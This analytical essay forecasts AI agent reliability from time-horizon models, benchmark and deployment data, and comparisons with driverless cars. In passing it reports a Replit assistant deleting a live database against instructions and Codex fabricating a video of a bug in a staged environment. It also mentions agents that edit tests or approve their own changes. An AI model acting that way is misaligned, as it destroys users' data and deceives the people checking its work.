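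S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This would happen if a task were a series of steps with the same chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each one. A task twice as long has twice as many steps, so the chance of completing it is the square of the original chance. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks.

The longest task the agent can complete with probability *p* is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the longest task it can complete with 50% probability. For *p* = 99%, log₂(1/p) is about 0.0145, so a 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 23 minutes at 99%. At 99.9% it is 2.3 minutes.

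Under the model, the chance of failure on tasks much shorter than the horizon is close to 0.69 × t/h, so doubling the horizon roughly halves it. Each further nine of reliability requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate, which takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 12 months.

For example, the best public models would fail about 2.5% of one-hour tasks today and about 0.25% a year from now. They would reach 99.99% reliability after eight doublings, in the spring of 2029.

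### What the calculation assumes

Gaining one nine a year depends on the horizon continuing to double every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change the time per nine by about a month, though this doesn't show that the trend will continue. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 99% horizon could be anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes even if the constant-hazard model were exactly right.

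The trend may also differ in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in software and reasoning tasks, but about every 20 months for Tesla's supervised self-driving system. At that rate, each additional nine of reliability would take five and a half years.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the failure rate keeps falling in proportion to task length, even for very short tasks. But an agent might have a small chance of misunderstanding any request, however short. If that chance were 1%, the agent's reliability could not exceed 99%, no matter how much its horizon increased.

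### Evidence against a constant hazard

Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, with little change as the AI models improved. For people it was about 0.37. An agent therefore does better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, but worse on short ones.

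Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's curve, the log-logistic, which fitted slightly better. The table shows all three curves for a 27-hour horizon, with a *k* of 0.6 for the Weibull. METR's curve has a typical slope, at which doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

| | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
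| Horizon at 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Horizon at 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time to gain one nine at a fixed task length | 12 months | 14 months | 20 months |

The curves differ by a factor of two at 80%, where METR has data, but by a factor of 17 at 99%, where it has little. Ord reports an even larger gap for the curves Hamilton fitted, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the log-logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right. The 23-minute figure is best treated as optimistic.

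GPT-5's results are also evidence against a constant hazard. From its 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the reported figure is 25. The Weibull model predicts 21 minutes and METR's curve predicts 28. METR took the 25 minutes from its own fitted curve, so the figure can't show which of those two is more accurate.

The hazard may decline because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent gets far into a task, the task is probably one of those it can do, so the risk of failure falls. An agent with a 50% average success rate can therefore have a much higher or lower chance of success on a particular task. A company that could identify the reliable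 third in advance could use the agent only for those tasks and get far fewer failures than the average suggests.

The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. The 2.3-minute and 23-minute horizons both lie in this range. If tasks of those two lengths are almost equally hard for an agent, it can't fail ten times as often on the longer ones, though the constant-hazard model requires it to.

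### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents do on its own researchers' work, grouping tasks by how long a person would need. Agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

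These figures are another test of the constant-hazard model. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so the model predicts that their success rate will be the square of the shorter group's. The predicted rates are 21% in October and 5% in March, well below the 35% and 13% that OpenAI reported. A Weibull curve with *k* around 0.45 fits both months. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task length, but it agrees with Hamilton's result on a separate set of tasks.

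If the shorter tasks take three hours on average, the same curves give a 50% horizon of about 0.6 hours in March and 2.3 hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the doubling time is a little under four months, close to METR's. These estimates are rough because they use only two groups of tasks. They suggest that real work is much harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, but that progress at 50% success may be about as fast.

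Naam (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores for matching models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If so, progress may be slower at high reliability than at 50%, and each additional nine of reliability would take longer.

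Part of the gap could come from the tasks. Naam discusses the objection that some may be impossible as written, and researchers may assign harder work as they come to trust the agents more. But users also face unclear requests and missing information, so a test without these problems will overestimate an agent's reliability in practice.

Agents' reliability depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single time horizon for all research work does not show that difference.

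### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A success rate also doesn't measure whether an agent gives the same result twice, or how much damage it does when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four measures of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

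The models did two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the team used the other 26.

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Low in all models, with little improvement |
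| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many still failed after rewording |
| Predictability | Ask agents how confident they are in their work | Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA no better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a language model check for violations, such as wrong refunds | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

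The team combined the first three into an overall score and kept safety separate, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

This does not mean agents fail as often as they did two years ago. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent can therefore become much more useful while its consistency score falls. The score shows how predictable an agent's outcomes are, but it can't be converted into nines of reliability.

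The samples are also too small to show high reliability. The τ-bench test had 130 runs per model under normal conditions. Even with no failures, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below 2.3%. Because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks, they provide less evidence than 130 different tasks would. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including using only one software setup for each benchmark and relying on a language model to judge safety.

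The result on predictability may matter most for deployment. An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can stop and ask a person, as Waymo's cars do. If it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, a person has to check all of its work. Better calibration alone does not solve this. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which tasks it failed.

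*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A benchmark that scores only the final result would count the deletion the same as a wrong answer to a trivia question.

### Driving rates in hours

Time horizons are measured in hours and crash rates per mile, so comparing them seems to require only an average speed. At an assumed 15 mph, a million miles takes about 67,000 hours. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is then about one per 100,000 hours of driving, and the human benchmark of 3.77 is about one per 18,000 hours.

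The cars' 100,000 hours and an agent's 27 hours measure different kinds of failure, so they don't show that the cars are thousands of times more reliable. An agent fails in METR's tests whenever it doesn't complete the task correctly, even if it does no harm. A car that stops and waits for help has also failed to complete its task unaided, but it has not injured anyone.

The hours also measure different things. The agent's hours are the time a skilled person would need for one connected piece of work, while the car's are clock time added up over many separate trips. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, 100,000 hours of taxi driving is a very large number of short tasks.

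An agent's failure rate is most fairly compared with how often a car needs human help, which Waymo does not disclose. California's figure is 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles, or one every 14 hours at 15 mph. That is only a rough substitute for Waymo's undisclosed rate, but it is far closer to the agents' range than the crash rate is.

A fair counterpart to the crash rate would be the number of times per hour of work that agents cause serious damage, such as deleting a customer's database. Calculating it would require developers to report both the incidents and the total hours. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was below one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of work without an incident.

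## Whether driving is a good guide to general AI agents

Driving software took about six years to go from near-perfect demonstrations to a small public service. Forecasters disagree about whether general AI agents will take that long, partly because they have different milestones in mind. An agent may be useful under supervision long before it can work unsupervised or replace most of the people who do a job. Driverless cars began carrying the public without supervision in 2020, but they are nowhere near replacing most drivers. Waymo's reported mileage for the second quarter of 2026 works out to about 200 million miles a year, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Brooks recalls that Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence.

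### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. He expected it to take about a decade for agents to be able to work like an employee or intern.

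In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. He argues that people who see a 90% reliable system wrongly expect the last 10% to take only a tenth of the time and money already spent. He thinks going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was.

Even if each nine of reliability takes equal work, the time needed can vary a lot. Google's test cars improved by 1.4 nines over five years of California disengagement reports, or one nine every three and a half years. Karpathy's guess for Tesla implies one every 20 to 30 months. On METR's tasks, agents would gain one every 12 to 20 months if the current trend held. These figures are based on different kinds of failure, but they give no reason to expect agents to improve as slowly as cars did.

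If each extra nine of reliability takes 12 to 20 months, an agent that needs one more to do a job well enough is a year or two away, while one that needs four more is four to seven years away.

Karpathy argued that production software needs to be as reliable as driving, because a single mistake could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He is right about the worst case. But most coding mistakes have to get past tests, reviewers and a staged release before they hurt anyone, while a car's onboard checks have a fraction of a second to catch a mistake. If a coding agent makes a mistake in 5% of its changes and the software checks catch 99% of those mistakes, one change in 2,000 reaches users with a mistake.

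An accident can also destroy the company responsible. Semafor attributes the slow rollout of Google's cars to this risk. It also cites a 2017 RAND report, which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Even so, a company may prefer to wait after what happened to Cruise. Few software bugs threaten the developer's survival, so software companies can release less reliable products.

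Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he was writing 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and by December agents were writing 80% of it. In February, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since".

This is evidence against his timeline, but it doesn't refute his argument about nines. He had based his estimate of a decade on intuition from 15 years in the field, and the first big change in his own work came about two months later. He still found that agents made subtle conceptual mistakes and relied on wrong assumptions, so he was describing a useful tool that needs supervision. An argument about how hard high reliability is to reach is a poor guide to when such a tool becomes useful.

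Supervision may also weaken as agents improve. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that he can't remember the last time he corrected the system and that he trusted it more and more. Drivers using Tesla's supervised system face the same problem, because people find it hard to keep watching for rare mistakes.

Karpathy was also cautious because he thought robotaxi companies had only moved the human driver out of sight. Waymo later reported that it had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, as described in Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Waymo has clearly removed most of the driving labour, though its cars still depend on those workers.

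### Learning through deployment

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. One of the main reasons it gives is the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably. It compares driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because its mistakes did no harm, while driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the one before.

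They expect a milder version of this problem in customer service and travel booking, where mistakes are less serious than in driving but still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult. Much of what workers know also isn't written down, so agents may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each company.

Waymo's record supports part of this argument. Its cars had been tested for years before they passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also describes idle Waymos in a parking lot that kept honking at one another in the middle of the night.

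Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers in their first few million driverless miles, so supervised driving and simulation must have produced most of the safety gain. Wide deployment mainly helped Waymo find rare faults and extend the service to harder places.

The loop of testing and improvement can run much faster for software. *Lab vs. Life* notes that supporters of short timelines expect developers to improve coding agents largely in the lab, because a computer can run and test code without waiting for customers. An Anthropic study, summarised in *Measuring agent autonomy*, found that the success rate of the company's coding agent on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic was judging its own product and may have chosen flattering measures, but the change is too fast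 to fit a model in which each improvement takes years of deployment.

There is less evidence of such speed elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress has to happen industry by industry, though it could also mean that companies started with the easiest market.

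*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the reliability gap exists and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but objects that they use these points to play down AI's likely impact. The objection is reasonable because slow adoption in one industry doesn't prevent fast adoption in another. A forecast that adoption will take decades may be accurate for power grids but too slow for software.

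### The mood of 2018

In January 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the AI industry felt a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018. Waymo was then planning to buy tens of thousands of minivans, and disappointment soon followed. In *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018*, Lee (2018) described a model in which people first expect too much of a new technology, then too little, before their views settle close to reality.

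Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area seven years and nine months after the minivan announcement. If AI agents took the same time from January 2025, they would operate unsupervised at large scale in late 2032. This assumes that agents improve at the pace of cars, but METR estimated that time horizons grew several times faster for software than for Tesla's supervised system. METR warns, however, that the driving data came from volunteers who may use the system only where it works well, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

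Expert opinion also differed between the two fields. Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving in ten cities, recalls that the people he knew who worked on driverless cars thought his forecasts were absurdly optimistic. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI would transform the economy within ten years, and the AI researchers he most respected thought that was too low. Those researchers could be wrong, and they have more reason than most to believe in their own work. But the mood among investors and executives was similar in both fields even though engineers' opinions differed, so mood is a weak basis for a forecast.

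Lee's comparison is more useful as a warning about announcements. A company that orders 62,000 minivans may sincerely but wrongly believe that it will need them soon, and an AI company that spends billions on data centres may be making the same mistake. Sceptics can be wrong too, since anyone who gave up on self-driving after 2018 would have missed Waymo's later success.

### Christiano's objection

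Christiano thinks people who expect reliability to hold back AI in general are relying too heavily on the example of driving. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and the main difficulty is staying alert for rare moments when a mistake could kill someone. A software engineer, by contrast, can think for an hour, write a test and try again. In many jobs, doing well in exceptional moments matters more than avoiding failure in them.

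He also doubts that driving is an easier problem that AI should have solved before intellectual work. Evolution has made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. On that view, the long delay in driving is weak evidence of how long AI will take to learn office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor do offer examples besides driving. Epic, a health-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis that performed well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The gap between tests and real use therefore also occurs outside driving. Christiano agrees that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is large throughout machine learning, but disagrees about how much reliability most jobs need.

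His argument depends on checking and retrying. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, attempts are independent and a perfect test identifies the successes, three attempts raise the success rate to 99.2%. But attempts by the same model are not independent, and it fails some tasks every time. If a third of tasks are like that, as in METR's results for GPT-5 on longer tasks, even unlimited retries would leave the overall success rate at about two-thirds. The test would still identify the failures, so a person could take over.

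Checks can also go wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the program working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found the video showed an artificial environment built to display the fault. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver.

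Luu's experience supports Christiano's view, because the mistakes only wasted some time. It also shows that a check is much less useful when the agent being checked can produce the evidence for the check. A developer who had trusted the video would have changed the wrong code.

### Constraints that office work lacks

A driverless car has to carry its own computer. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) explains that the car makes all its driving decisions onboard, within milliseconds, on hardware that has to survive vibration and extreme temperatures. Waymo increased its cars' computing power twentyfold in eight years, doubling it about every 22 months, but still has to distil its largest models into smaller ones that fit. An office agent can run in a data centre, take several minutes over a decision and switch to a larger model when one becomes available. Karpathy accepted most of this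 point, but noted that serving millions of office agents would also require a lot of computing power.

The risk of physical harm slows the development of driverless cars more than the hardware does, because it limits how freely a company can experiment. A coding agent can fail a million times in a closed test environment without hurting anyone. Driverless cars also need permits, but these account for only a small part of the delay. Most office software needs no permit, although medicine, law and finance have their own rules.

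Software is also cheaper to expand. To add a taxi, Waymo needs another car and somewhere to charge and clean it, while an AI company can start another copy of a model in seconds. Karpathy agreed that working with "bits" is a million times easier than working with anything physical.

Patel also objected that much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. If so, putting an agent into a new job might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. METR's data suggest it is harder. On tasks that require using a computer through its screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind, which is a substantial lag but much shorter than the delay in driving.

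These advantages might eventually help cars as well. Axios notes that rapid advances in AI could still provide a faster way to develop driverless cars than Waymo's. If so, the slow progress so far would be a poor guide even to future progress in self-driving.

### Ways in which agents are harder

Unlike a Waymo, a general agent has no fixed operating domain unless its user creates one, for example by limiting which files it can change or how much money it can spend. Karpathy similarly called driving one of thousands of things people do, and said software engineering has much more "surface area". Restricting an agent makes it safer but also less general, so a good record on restricted tasks is weak evidence of its reliability on other tasks.

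An agent that reads email or talks to customers will also encounter some people who are trying to trick it. Protesters have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, but most road users are trying to avoid a collision. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, the company might never notice it in ordinary use. An attacker who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others which wording worked. An average failure rate measured on honest users doesn't account for this.

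A car in trouble can usually pull over, which is safe on most streets. Many agents can stop safely before they act but not halfway through. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping may leave some records in both places and others in neither. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, only 0.8% of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface are irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. But the risk adds up over a long task. If every task took 100 actions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. In practice such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, where the agent could wait for approval before taking them.

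People already provide much of this protection. The same study found a human in the loop for 73% of actions, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that users give agents much less autonomy than the agents' measured abilities would allow. So the low rate of irreversible actions is partly due to users' caution, and it could rise as they give agents more freedom.

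Agents also have no equivalent of Waymo's crash rate and no agreed human benchmark, and the available substitutes are poor. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted 91.5% of changes from Claude Code and 43.3% of those from Google's Jules. But an agent can sometimes approve its own change, so a high acceptance rate may only mean that nobody reviewed the changes. Without better data, outsiders would not know if agents became as reliable as people.

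Finally, thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, so they can all have the same error, as Waymo's cars have. The error may be harder to fix than in a fleet, because each company connects the model to different tools and may delay an update that disrupts its work.

### Comparing jobs by their features

Whether the driving record applies to a job depends on how much harm a failure does, whether anyone can undo that harm, and how easily a person or program can check the work before it takes effect. It also depends on how well a company can limit the situations an agent faces and how much developers learn from each failure.

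| Feature | Driverless taxi | Coding agent with tests | Refund agent | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | Up to several deaths | From a failed test to a major data leak | Usually the price of one order | Up to a blackout affecting millions |
| Ability to undo it | None after a crash | High before release, lower afterwards | Partial | Power can return, but the damage remains |
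| Ease of checking | Low, because there is little time | High where good tests exist | Moderate, because customers' stories are hard to verify | High for known faults, low for new ones |
| Boundedness | Limited area, unlimited situations | Depends on the agent's access | High with spending caps | Known network, unlimited situations |
| Feedback per failure | Detailed, but serious failures are rare | Fast and plentiful | Slow and one-sided | Detailed, but serious failures are very rare |

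### A coding agent with tests

Coding differs from driving in almost every feature that delayed self-driving cars. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the program, run the tests and discard a bad change. A failed test returns an error message within seconds, and developers can train agents on millions of such results.

The long tail of rare situations does carry over from driving to general agents. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test, much as Waymo's cars met situations that its simulations had left out. Security flaws are the clearest example, because they often do no visible harm until an attacker finds them. Tests also lose value if the agent can edit them.

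Agents have already reached first useful service, as Karpathy's change of mind illustrates. OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks allow a rough forecast for unsupervised service. Those results imply a 2.3-hour horizon. If it kept doubling roughly every four months, agents would complete 99% of one-hour tasks by about mid-2028 under the constant-hazard model, or in late 2030 under the Weibull curve, which fits OpenAI's figures better.

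Good tests would bring these dates forward. If tests caught nine in ten of the agent's failures, a 90% success rate would be enough to keep undetected failures to 1%. Agents would reach 90% between spring 2027 and mid-2028, one to two and a half years sooner. Companies can already write tests this good. These dates are extrapolated from very little data, but they support a forecast that agents will make well-tested, reversible changes unsupervised in 2027 or 2028. Code that handles payments or medical devices should take longer.

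Agents will probably write most code well before companies can do without most of the people who now write it. The time horizons that METR measures compare agents with newcomers, not with employees who have years of context. Someone also has to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. The slow spread of driverless cars is weak evidence about how far apart these two changes will be, because agents, unlike cars, don't have to be built in a factory.

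### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

Handling refunds requires far less reliability than driving. Suppose refund requests average $40 and an agent wrongly pays 3% of them. Those mistakes cost an average of $1.20 per request. If an employee costs $30 an hour and spends six minutes on each request, the labour alone costs $3. The agent could therefore save money with fewer than two nines of reliability, as long as its other mistakes, such as refusing valid claims, were not much worse than an employee's.

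The most relevant part of the driving record is Waymo's combination of a limited operating domain and remote help. A company can do something similar by letting the agent approve refunds under $50 and sending larger or more unusual claims to a person. If the agent sent 10% of the 10,000 requests to people, and each took six minutes, about 13 people on eight-hour shifts could handle them, compared with 125 for all the requests. This works only if the agent can identify the difficult cases, and newer models were no better at that than older ones on one of Rabanser and colleagues' two benchmarks.

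Customer feedback would be misleading because people whose valid claims the agent rejects will complain, but those who receive too much money usually won't. If the company retrained its agent on complaints alone, the agent would approve refunds more and more freely. To avoid this, the company would have to audit a random sample of approved refunds.

This job is harder than driving mainly because some people will deliberately try to exploit the agent. If a trick produced a $40 refund and people used it 5,000 times before anyone noticed, the company would lose $200,000. A daily limit on total refunds would contain the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar safeguard in finance, where regulators introduced automatic trading halts after the sudden market crash of 2010. Limits on refunds also weaken their argument that it will be hard for customer-service agents to learn from real use,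 since a company can start with a cap of $10 per refund and raise it as the agent improves.

A forecaster should expect this job to reach unsupervised service first, with AI agents routinely approving small refunds by the end of 2027. They could then replace much of the workforce within several years, because the work is easy to divide and each company can expand at its own pace. Some people would probably keep their jobs for much longer, handling disputes, fraud and distressed customers.

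### An agent running a power grid

The driving record applies most directly to an agent running a power grid, though a grid is harder in several respects. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the agent can't pause for an hour to think, and it has no equivalent of pulling over. A grid failure can also spread and affect far more people than a car crash. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, which left operators unaware of problems on their power lines and contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

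Evidence would also accumulate very slowly. If a region averaged one major blackout every 20 years, then by the rule of three an agent would have to run its grid for 60 years without one to show that it was no worse. Ten similar regions could collect that much experience in six years, but only if their failures were independent. Grids that ran the same model could share a flaw, and a failure in one grid can spread to its neighbours.

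Simulators could replace some of this experience, because engineers understand the physics of grids well. They can disconnect any line in a simulation and see what the agent does. As with driving, the difficulty is events that nobody thought to simulate, such as an unusual combination of weather, equipment faults and a cyberattack. Engineers could also repeat Epic's mistake with sepsis if they tested an agent on archived data that operators had corrected afterwards, because the agent would have better information in the test than during a real emergency.

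The financial incentive to replace operators is weaker than in driving. A taxi company can save a driver's wages in every car, but a utility may serve millions of people with a few dozen control-room operators, so removing them would save each customer very little. It would also expose the utility to an enormous loss. A system that forecasts demand or suggests ways to relieve an overloaded line offers much of the benefit while a person remains in charge.

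Agents will therefore probably become useful advisers within the next few years, and later control small parts of the system without supervision, such as a battery site with fixed limits. Even if an agent were good enough to begin trials in 2028, a few years of supervised operation and six years of evidence from ten regions would take until the late 2030s. Strong proofs about the control software could shorten this, as they could for cars. A reasonable forecast might give a one-in-ten chance that an agent will run any large grid without human operators by 2035. Widespread replacement of control-room staff should take longer still, because utilities would need people who stay in practice and can take over in an emergency.
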